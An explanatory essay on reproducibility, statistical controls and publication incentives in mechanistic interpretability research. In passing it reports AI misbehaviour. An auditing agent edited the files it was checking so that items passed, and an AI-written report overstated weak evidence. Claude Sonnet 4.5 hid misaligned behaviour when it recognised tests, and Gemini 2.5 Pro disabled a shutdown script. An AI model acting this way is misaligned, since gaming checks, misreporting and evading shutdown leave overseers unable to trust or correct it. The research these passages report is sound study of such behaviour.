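Benchmarks compare methods on the same problem, while replications test whether a particular published finding can be reproduced. Repeating a psychology experiment requires new volunteers, but interpretability researchers can give the same model the same sentences and get the same numbers, so an exact rerun mostly tests the code. A more demanding test changes something that shouldn't matter much, such as the choice of example sentences.

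### Running one circuit search a hundred times

Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard of Université Grenoble Alpes applied this test to circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the Mary-and-John sentences, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to predict a later year than the one in the prompt. They found the circuits with several kinds of attribution patching and varied four things:

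- **The sample.** They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples with replacement, so that some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each dataset.
- **The sentences.** They generated new examples of the same kind, or paraphrased the prompts.
- **The altered input.** They added random noise to the vectors that represent the words, and changed its strength.
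- **The settings.** They changed the way of estimating each connection's effect, of combining the estimates across examples, and of choosing replacement activations.

To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, score 14/26 = 0.54. These are the averages over models and tasks:

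| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average circuit scored well below that. However, a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so the first row partly measures the effect of having less data. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because it leaves out subject-verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

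The instability starts with the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, where the team had enough compute for exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average. Circuit-finding methods use these scores to decide which connections to keep, so a slight change in the scores can reverse the decision for any connection near the cut-off.

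The settings could matter even more than the sample. On Greater-Than, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-trained Llama. The overlap of 0.086 means that they had only three connections in common:

3 / (10 + 28 − 3) = 0.086.

Some of this gap comes from the difference in size, since the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. But both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the inputs, so neither circuit is preferable by that measure.

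The overlap for Mary and John in the same model was also very low, at times only 0.071, but this is weaker evidence that circuits are unstable. Every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so we can infer little from them about the stability of circuits that match the model well.

The study also treats all connections alike. A circuit could have a few important connections that appear every time and many minor ones that appear only sometimes, and the index would still be low.

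### One network with several explanations

More data would reduce the variation that comes from small samples, but it wouldn't help if the network had several equally good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

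There are several ways to build this function out of simpler logical steps. One is to calculate "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", and answer 1 if only the first is true. Another is to calculate "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*", and answer 1 if either is true:

| *a*, *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | Answer | *a* without *b* | *b* without *a* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
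| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps, so a test of the network's internals should be able to distinguish them.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies for explaining a network. They first searched for circuits that reproduced the network's answers, then interpreted the neurons in them. Several circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Next, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the steps, testing each match with the kind of activation swap used in distributed alignment search. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

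Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so they provide little evidence for ruling out an explanation. A language task has far more inputs, but a language model also has far more components from which to build alternative explanations. The experiment shows that more than one explanation can pass the field's standard tests. It is not known how often a published circuit has an equally good alternative.

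Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One option is to accept any explanation that helps people predict or control the network. That may be enough for forecasting a model's answers, but it is riskier for removing a dangerous ability, because disabling the mechanism that one explanation describes could leave another working mechanism in place.

### When variation is real

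Some of the instability may reflect how the network actually works. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce a behaviour, a search on one set of sentences might select the first head and a search on another set the second, which would reduce the overlap between the two circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), another paper by Méloux and others, calls this overdetermination and treats it as a common feature of neural networks. The backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit are a familiar example.

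Larger samples could help separate redundancy from noise, because noise should shrink as the sample grows, while a redundant network should keep producing the same few alternative circuits. In GPT-2 small, the overlap scores from resampling sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if there were several distinct circuits. The researchers acknowledge that a few borderline connections could produce the same pattern.

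Replicating a result in a different model also requires a sensible definition of "the same circuit". In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine versions of Pythia at each of four sizes, trained on the same data from different random starting points. At all four sizes, these heads typically emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the model varied much more than their timing.

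Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the behaviour at the same position in another model. Looking for it only in "layer 3, head 1" of a second model would probably fail, while looking for any previous-token head that forms at around step 1,000 would probably succeed. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so his results don't establish that they served the same function in every model.

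This defence doesn't apply to the low overlaps between circuits in the instruction-trained Llama, because those circuits came from one trained model, in which every head and connection stays in the same place.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

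The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. Suppose a researcher screens 10,000 components that have no effect on a behaviour, and counts a result as a discovery if it would occur by chance only 1% of the time. On average, the screen will produce

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false discoveries.

If the network also contains 50 components that do matter, and the test detects every one, the researcher will have about 150 discoveries, two-thirds of them false.

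The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.000001 and the expected number of false discoveries to 0.01, but the researcher may miss real components with weak effects. Another remedy is to test the 150 candidates again on new data, as researchers did informally with the lamp neuron. Only about one of the 100 inert components should pass the second test.

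*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on BERT with random weights in place of its trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for patterns in its activations that matched each review's positive or negative label. They found weak correlations without a statistical correction, but did not expect them to survive one.

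A probe trained on the same network also predicted the labels with some success, which is harder to attribute to chance. Even with random weights, "dreadful" and "delightful" produce different activations, so the probe can learn which ones tend to occur in good reviews. The information comes from the text and the labels, so the network doesn't need to have learned anything about sentiment.

Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in transformers with random weights. A feature with a clear label may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model learned.

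The randomised-network control that Open Philanthropy recommended for probes can also be used with other methods. If a probe scored 85% on the trained network and 75% on the randomised one, for example, training would account for at most ten points of its score. When the researchers applied such a test to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They also suggest narrower controls, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint. They consider the random-network test a low bar, because a method can pass it and still leave several incompatible explanations possible.

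Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn substantially different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines whether the direction of a feature that doesn't reappear is missing from the second SAE, or whether the second SAE describes the same region with a different set of directions. Similarly, every location on a map can be described in terms of north and east or in terms of north-east and north-west, and the two systems cover the same ground without sharing a direction. If SAEs differ in this way, researchers can have more confidence in the region than in the individual features they have labelled within it.

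### Two reviewed papers that disagreed

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how small neural networks multiply the elements of a mathematical group. Stander and colleagues published a competing explanation in 2024. Both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible. A third paper concluded in 2025 that each was partly right, but that their experimental methods differed too much to compare the results directly.

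*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses the case to argue that peer review is not enough. Reviewers judge whether one paper's evidence supports its claims, so their approval indicated that each explanation was plausible, but not which one to believe. The case can also be read more favourably, since a second team challenged the first and a third resolved the dispute within about two years. One example doesn't show how many other published explanations conflict, or how many conflicts have gone unnoticed.

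The paper's remedy, continuous reviewing, would supplement peer review. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms on a shared platform, where others could respond at any time. Experts would turn the most useful lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on a random model, reporting unfavourable cases and trying several kinds of altered prompt. A separate system would track the experiments and assumptions behind each claim. If a patching result later proved to depend on one unusual prompt, readers could find the other claims that relied on that result.

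The proposal has a precedent in biology, where the MIAME standard specifies what researchers must report about experiments that measure gene activity. The proposal would need many more volunteers than ordinary review, and its supporters accept that the platform would be less useful without active participation.

They also accept that a young field benefits from freedom. Nobody yet knows exactly what good practice in MI should be, and strict rules could discourage a researcher from following up a strange neuron before having a hypothesis to test. Some early discoveries have held up well. Trott notes that researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, and that these heads form at similar points in training.

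This is a good argument for exploring with few restrictions, but a weaker one for publishing the results as established. A screen with 100 false candidates does little harm if the researcher calls them candidates and tests them on new data, but more harm if a paper presents ten of the most interesting as the circuit. The proposed guidelines would set only minimum requirements, and their supporters warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is correct.

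### AI agents as auditors

A reviewer who reads only a paper can't tell whether its code runs. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to check the code and data as well. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and works through a checklist with three parts:

1. **Coherence.** Do the results support the claims, and does the code do what the plan or paper describes?
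2. **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and does an independent attempt produce the same results?
3. **Generalisability.** Do the findings apply to another model, new data or a related task?

The researchers tested it on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by trying to replicate established papers and half by investigating open questions. The other 10 were code repositories written by people. One of three human experts assessed each project with the same checklist.

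MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and reported 51 that the experts had not. When the researchers removed its access to the code or its ability to run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average. People took 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human-written repositories.

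Some of the problems were serious. One AI-generated report on the Mary-and-John task described the evidence as strongly supporting its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another project reported a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples, while the full dataset gave 0.72. A human-written repository for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked code for the probes and for the tests against attacks.

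People caught different mistakes. In a study of multilingual prompts, a human expert noticed that a number presented as an average over the whole task came from translation alone.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, and the checklist counts faults such as repeated code, which doesn't necessarily affect a result. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much published mechanistic interpretability research fails to replicate.

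The 51 extra issues should also be treated with caution. The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were authors of the study and rated only the first of three runs. A project failed an item if any of the three runs failed it. If each run had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule would raise the chance to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. In early tests, the agent sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was supposed to check, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

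In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name that proposes hypotheses about AI models, runs the experiments, checks the results and revises its work. They measured how reliably it runs experiments by having it try to reproduce 16 existing papers. Human experts and the AI model Claude Opus 5 judged the results separately. Mechanist was more reliable than Claude Code alone or an earlier system called AI-Scientist.

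The 16 papers served as a test of Mechanist. If it failed to reproduce one, the paper might be wrong, or the system might have made a mistake. A person would have to find out which before counting the failure against the paper.

Mechanist also produces new claims that need checking. It reports that switching off one attention head in Pythia-1B reduced the model's accuracy at identifying what another person believes from 86% to 34%, while hardly affecting its general ability to predict text. Its workflow risks false discoveries because, when a conclusion isn't reliable enough, the system can revise the hypothesis and try again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. If it tried ten false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. Mechanist does retest supported conclusions with other methods, datasets or models, which should lower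 that risk. A record of every abandoned hypothesis would help readers judge the supported conclusions.

### Publishing replications at BlackboxNLP

BlackboxNLP (2026) has a special track on reproducibility for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results and then extend them, for example with statistical tests or a new model or dataset. The organisers particularly want controls (such as random baselines), measurements of effect size, and tests on different data and model configurations.

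BlackboxNLP (2026) also set up a Reproducibility Challenge, with submissions due at the end of July. Participants can compare a published method with stronger baselines, remove parts of it to see which matter, test whether it works elsewhere, or evaluate it differently. They can use NDIF to try the method on other models. The organisers encourage negative results in all four categories.

Authors were due to receive decisions on 8 September 2026, but no list of accepted replications had appeared by early October. The call doesn't specify whether special-track papers will appear in the proceedings alongside ordinary full papers. Inclusion could affect how much a replication helps a doctoral student's career.

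Machine learning as a whole is making a similar change. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which inspired the BlackboxNLP version, began in 2018 and becomes an official conference track this year, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026).

BlackboxNLP's participants choose which results to test. They may prefer papers that are famous, that have easy-to-use code, or that they already doubt, so the share of tested results that fail won't be a fair estimate of the failure rate across the field. To get one, researchers would have to pick published papers at random and report every attempt, including those that stalled because the code was missing.

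## Did publication rewards change the methods and questions?

Academics gain jobs, grants and reputation from accepted and cited papers. BlackboxNLP's organisers say that replications are typically hard to publish, so a student who checks someone else's circuit may get less credit than one who invents a method. Participants disagree about how much these rewards have changed mechanistic interpretability (MI), and most of them are also defending the kind of research they do.

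### Whether to publish at all

Until about mid-2023, much of the MI community ignored academic rewards, and some members thought publication was dangerous. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, discussed the question with other AI safety researchers.

They worried most that understanding a network might help someone build a more powerful one. They knew of two papers on improving AI systems that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. But they knew of no attempt to make a network easier to interpret that had also made it more capable. They thought interpretability might have been too far behind to be useful for anything, and that this could change.

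Hobbhahn and Chan also gave reasons to publish. Newcomers could build on the work, and researchers would check their findings more carefully if they expected others to read them. Academics needed papers for their careers, because universities usually don't count even good blog posts as research.

Some researchers recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered a foundational insight into how networks work riskier than the discovery of another circuit. If researchers followed this advice, the public literature would contain many small circuits and few deep ideas. Some critics say academic rewards produce the same pattern. Caution could explain some of it, but it is unknown how much work the community held back.

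The people they consulted disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared results only among its members and promised not to use them to build more capable systems. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* takes a milder position, mainly that openness has costs. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and wanted a large field that included academics. He cared more about what research the field valued than about who could read it, and he did not want a field "where the goal is to make a number go up".

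A commenter with mathematics students at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit academics aggressively. They predicted that colleagues would join if the work was interesting or likely to bring status, and that these newcomers would prefer topics useful for capabilities as well as safety. They also expected successful recruitment to weaken the forum's influence over what people published. The recruitment succeeded, and Lawrence Chan helped organise the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability the following year.

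### What academics brought with them

In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov complained that a new paper ignored about five years of NLP research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

Such baselines can change a conclusion. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues were still showing MI researchers a similar problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

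The MI community's ignorance of NLP also had a precedent in machine learning more broadly. At ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers referred to the vision conference CVPR as to any ACL conference. Someone who came to language models through general machine learning could easily have missed the NLP literature.

Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger have pressed for stronger causal evidence that traces a complete path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't provide such a path. If a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", the heads explain how it looks back to what followed an earlier "A". A complete account would also explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the result into a prediction. Mueller, Geiger and Belinkov later worked together on the MIB benchmark.

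Academics deserve only part of the credit for causal tests. They introduced activation patching to neural networks, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that MI researchers who studied attention patterns confirmed their findings with causal tests more often than earlier NLP researchers had.

These contributions also depended on what the academics knew, which is different from what conferences rewarded. Belinkov posted his complaint on social media, which earned him no publication, and a company could have got the same advice by hiring him. Publication rewards would explain the improvement only if reviewers made researchers add baselines and causal tests they would otherwise have left out.

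### Methods before goals

Moshkovitz and colleagues think explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to test it. As a result, findings are difficult to compare or build on.

They consider the objection that deep learning also developed methods first and theory later. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because everyone could see predictions improve. Explainability has no equivalent, so more methods may only add to the confusion. They largely exempt scientific research on a model's internals from this criticism.

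They say little about incentives, but suggest that machine learning researchers may avoid studies with human users because these are slow and expensive. Such studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which is some evidence that researchers adapt to what a venue expects. However, people who publish there may also have more training in running experiments with people.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites Stephen Casper of MIT for the related criticism that MI researchers demonstrate their methods on hand-picked examples, and for the view that MI needs the rigour of engineering. He also told Hobbhahn and Chan that much of the field's work might not be very relevant to engineers trying to make models either safer or more capable.

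Casper made these criticisms in 2023, when the MI community was only beginning to publish at academic conferences. If cherry-picking examples was already common on forums, conference reviewers can't have introduced the practice, though they may have allowed it to continue.

Stanford's Christopher Potts is more optimistic about interpretability, but he also wants work with a clear path from analysis to improvement. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites studies of attention that have led to fundamental improvements in models, including studies of "attention sinks", words that attract a great deal of attention whatever they mean. Potts says such analysis can be informal and rely on intuition, unlike the highly structured kind most prominent in interpretability research. If reviewers prefer the structured kind, they may be discouraging some of the most useful work.

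Companies have made some of the mistakes that critics associate with academia. Nanda and his team describe their 2024 research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025. They judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. They improved that score but later considered their reliance on it a significant error, because they couldn't say what a slightly better score allowed anyone to do. They also admit to a bias towards "fancy" techniques.

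A team that doesn't depend on tenure or grants can therefore still focus on improving a score. Google DeepMind is an imperfect counterexample, though, because its researchers also publish at conferences and may want academic recognition.

### A new name for existing research

Some of the growth in MI papers may be relabelling. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many NLP researchers had good reasons to adopt the name. Students who wanted to work on MI needed advisers, and funders needed people to give grants to. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had distributed millions of dollars for MI research. They add, only half seriously, that free pizza was another reason, because student societies at elite universities discussed MI and the risk of human extinction over meals.

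They quote Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, who could see little difference between mechanistic and other interpretability beyond "the authors' social network".

Several academics studied model internals for years before using the term "mechanistic interpretability", which fits the idea that researchers relabelled their existing work. Relabelling could bring real rewards without changing the research. But these rewards are mostly money, attention and students, and only partly publications. A professor might put the term on a laboratory website to attract doctoral applicants and continue to submit the same kind of paper to the same conference.

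The argument doesn't explain why NLP researchers built MIB and wrote long surveys under the label, since they could have adopted it without doing either. Wanting to engage with the MI community is also a reason to use the label, even without a financial reward.

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that AI safety researchers might turn away from MI and take generous resources with them. That would be a good test of whether academics adopted the term for money and students. If they did, they should drop it when another term attracts more of both, even if they continue the same experiments. The 2026 workshop received a record number of submissions a few months after Google DeepMind changed direction, so there is no sign that academics had dropped the term by then.

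### Topics from company laboratories

The history of SAEs is good evidence that companies influenced the choice of topics. NLP researchers had been studying sparse representations since at least 2018, but the rush of work on SAEs came after Anthropic's promising results in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups, all from 2024.

Publication rewards alone don't easily explain why academics waited five years. Anthropic's results showed that the approach could work on a language model, and the company's prominence helped other researchers notice. The follow-ups included Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and a social media post in which EleutherAI announced SAEs for Llama 3 8B, so not all of them were academic papers.

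In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic of MI complained of a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah. The critic thought this had kept Olah's approach dominant for years despite foreseeable problems. One hostile comment is weak evidence of why other people chose their topics, but it suggests that reputation mattered outside the formal publication system.

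Company results and academic rewards can also reinforce each other. A famous company result gives a student a topic that reviewers recognise and an obvious baseline, and the project becomes much shorter once the company releases its tools. The prospect of a publication gives the student a reason to take up the topic quickly.

Academics have influenced companies as well. Google DeepMind's team credits Casper and Potts, among others, with making many of its arguments first.

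### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda and summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of MI was "probably dead". Nanda's team then explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks, though it still considered this worth pursuing as one bet among several. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for a future problem.

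One of Google DeepMind's main examples comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of safety tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a vector for awareness of being tested, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

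Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour rather than revealed it. The team doesn't think this happened.

In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and traced this to confusion over two instructions, one to finish its tasks and the other to allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always did so. This experiment used none of the model's activations, so it isn't MI under most definitions. The team's own definition now includes any work that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour.

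Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replied within days that the ambitious programme was making good progress. Researchers were finding simpler circuits that matched their models more faithfully. Gao thinks that a full mechanistic understanding would make it much easier to work out what is really happening inside a model.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) was an academic's answer, given at that month's NeurIPS workshop. Bau compared pragmatic researchers to Venetian glassmakers who made spectacles, and curious ones to Galileo, who used Venetian glass to look at the sky when there was no practical reason to. A reader objected that Galileo was already trying to settle a major scientific question. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and added context to the story.

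Bau divides his laboratory's goals into detecting deception, helping people understand more, and basic science. His talk defended basic science, but he considers helping people understand more the most important goal. He recommends research by Lisa Schut and colleagues on teaching people things that only AI systems have learned.

The two camps agree on more than their labels suggest. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but recommends that they set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they found. Team members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each approach gets something important right and misses something.

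Google DeepMind thinks researchers' personalities and incentives already produce too much curiosity-driven science. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues instead that the danger lies in measuring success by a chosen test, which favours methods that beat baselines over work that leads to understanding. Google DeepMind recognises this risk. For example, a lie detector might pass a test by spotting sentences such as "I should lie now" and then fail to detect a model that lies without writing such sentences.

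The team denies that it changed direction to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom. Outsiders can't easily check this. But Casper and others outside AI companies had already argued for more practical work, so the team could have reached its conclusions without a commercial motive.

The debate soon reached universities. In February 2026, a Google DeepMind researcher presented the pragmatic approach at EnCORE's interpretability workshop at UC San Diego. By July, about eight months after the company team announced its decision, the debate was also a theme of the ICML workshop that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno had proposed.

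### From forum posts to method papers

A common claim is that academics replaced exploratory forum posts with papers about new methods. A hiring committee will count a paper but probably not a post, and reviewers can easily recognise a new method as original. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* points out that some useful results are too small for a paper and remain buried in chats or threads. As people put more effort into papers, they may stop writing up these results at all.

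Nanda's work on grokking is an early example of the move to papers. Grokking occurs when a small network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. The work spread among academic interpretability researchers through a viral Twitter thread, and Nanda and his colleagues presented it at a conference in 2023. But its main contribution is an explanation of a puzzling behaviour rather than a new method.

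Anthropic's 2023 report on sparse autoencoders was about a method, and the company published it on its own website. Researchers' move away from forums and their turn to methods are therefore separate changes. Only the move away from forums is well documented, since the share of explainability papers that proposed new methods barely changed as mechanistic interpretability grew.

The success of SAEs could explain why researchers turned to working on methods, even if academic rewards played no part. SAEs were promising but had obvious faults, and many researchers would naturally try to fix them.

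MATS could provide a good comparison because some of its trainees start doctorates and others join companies. Researchers could collect everything each person wrote before and after leaving MATS, including forum posts, and calculate the share that introduced a new method. If that share rose among the doctoral students but not among those who joined companies, publication rewards would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to compare each person's later work with their earlier work, since people who already enjoy inventing methods may be more likely to choose a doctorate.

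### From single cases to shared tests

The best example of this change is the move from the Mary-and-John study in 2022 to the MIB benchmark in 2025. Reviewers can quickly judge a new method from a table of results, and people who build a benchmark can expect a citation from everyone who uses it. MIB was developed outside of companies, which fits the explanation that academic publication rewards drove the change.

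But comparisons also become more useful as methods accumulate, because researchers with ten ways to find a circuit need help choosing one. Google DeepMind compared SAE designs on standard measures in 2024 for its own research. Academic rewards may therefore better explain why university researchers built MIB than why the field began making comparisons.

One could find out by looking at what researchers do when no publication is at stake. If company teams use MIB to choose tools for internal audits, shared tests have practical value beyond publication. If nearly all its leaderboard entries arrive shortly before conference deadlines and nobody uses the winning methods afterwards, publication is probably the main motive.

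### From explanation to use

Publication rewards could encourage practical work if reviewers and organisers asked for it, as the organisers of the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability did. Practical results such as "our method catches more false answers" are also easy to put in an abstract. But the same rewards can favour a quick demonstration over real use. A researcher can test a detector on a public dataset in a few weeks, while testing whether it helps engineers make better decisions would require recruiting engineers.

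The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of practical use, and it had little to do with academic rewards. Anthropic had a model to examine before release, and its usual tests had stopped working. Models had also begun to behave differently when tested. According to Google DeepMind, researchers had discussed this possibility for years but saw almost no real examples before 2025. With so few examples to study, nobody could have written a useful paper in 2022 about stopping that behaviour.

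Grants are another possible cause, because funders' conditions, such as comparison with simpler methods, affect academics before they have a paper to submit.

Samuel Marks's work before and after he joined Anthropic offers one way to compare research inside and outside universities. His 2024 study of subject-verb agreement had mostly academic co-authors. At Anthropic, he was first author of a 2025 study in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. The change in topic would fit the idea that companies reward practical use more than universities do. But models had also improved between the two studies, and he may have moved because his interests had already changed.

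A larger study could follow many such moves in both directions and compare each person with colleagues who stayed. It could also compare grant applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. If only the winners turned to practical work, the funder's conditions would explain the change better than publication rewards would.

### Models that fit the budget

Conferences have fixed deadlines, and most academic laboratories have few GPUs. A student with three months and one GPU has good reason to choose a small model, a familiar behaviour and a circuit that someone else has already mapped. These choices become even safer when reviewers accept papers that make them.

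GPT-2 small is the best example. Researchers traced the Mary-and-John circuit in this model in 2022 and were still testing circuit searches on it in 2026. The Google DeepMind team now says that GPT-2 small and toy models are so far from current systems that their quirks may not generalise, and it demands a better justification for projects that use them.

There are also scientific reasons to use small models. For the team that ran a circuit search a hundred times, exact patching was practical only on GPT-2 small, and researchers can check every possible explanation only in much smaller networks. These experiments would be impractical on a large model even without a deadline. Company releases also influence the choice, because a student can start work immediately on a model that already has SAEs.

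Some short deadlines come from labs rather than conferences. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration is shorter than most conference cycles. By contrast, a team of five led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic often explores first and looks for an objective test later. In one project Lindsey supervised, trainees spent a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction in the model's activations associated with its usual "assistant" character. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which offer more easy discoveries.

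Some pragmatic methods could help academics with small budgets study larger models. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning or change its prompt without owning GPUs, although neither method shows which components produce the behaviour.

NDIF makes it possible to separate the effects of money and deadlines. If laboratories that gain free access to a 405-billion-parameter model continue to publish mainly on GPT-2, a lack of GPUs can't fully explain that choice. To test the effect of deadlines, one could compare conference papers with papers by the same researchers in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accepts submissions year-round. If the journal papers used larger models and less familiar tasks, that would suggest conference deadlines had limited what these researchers tried.
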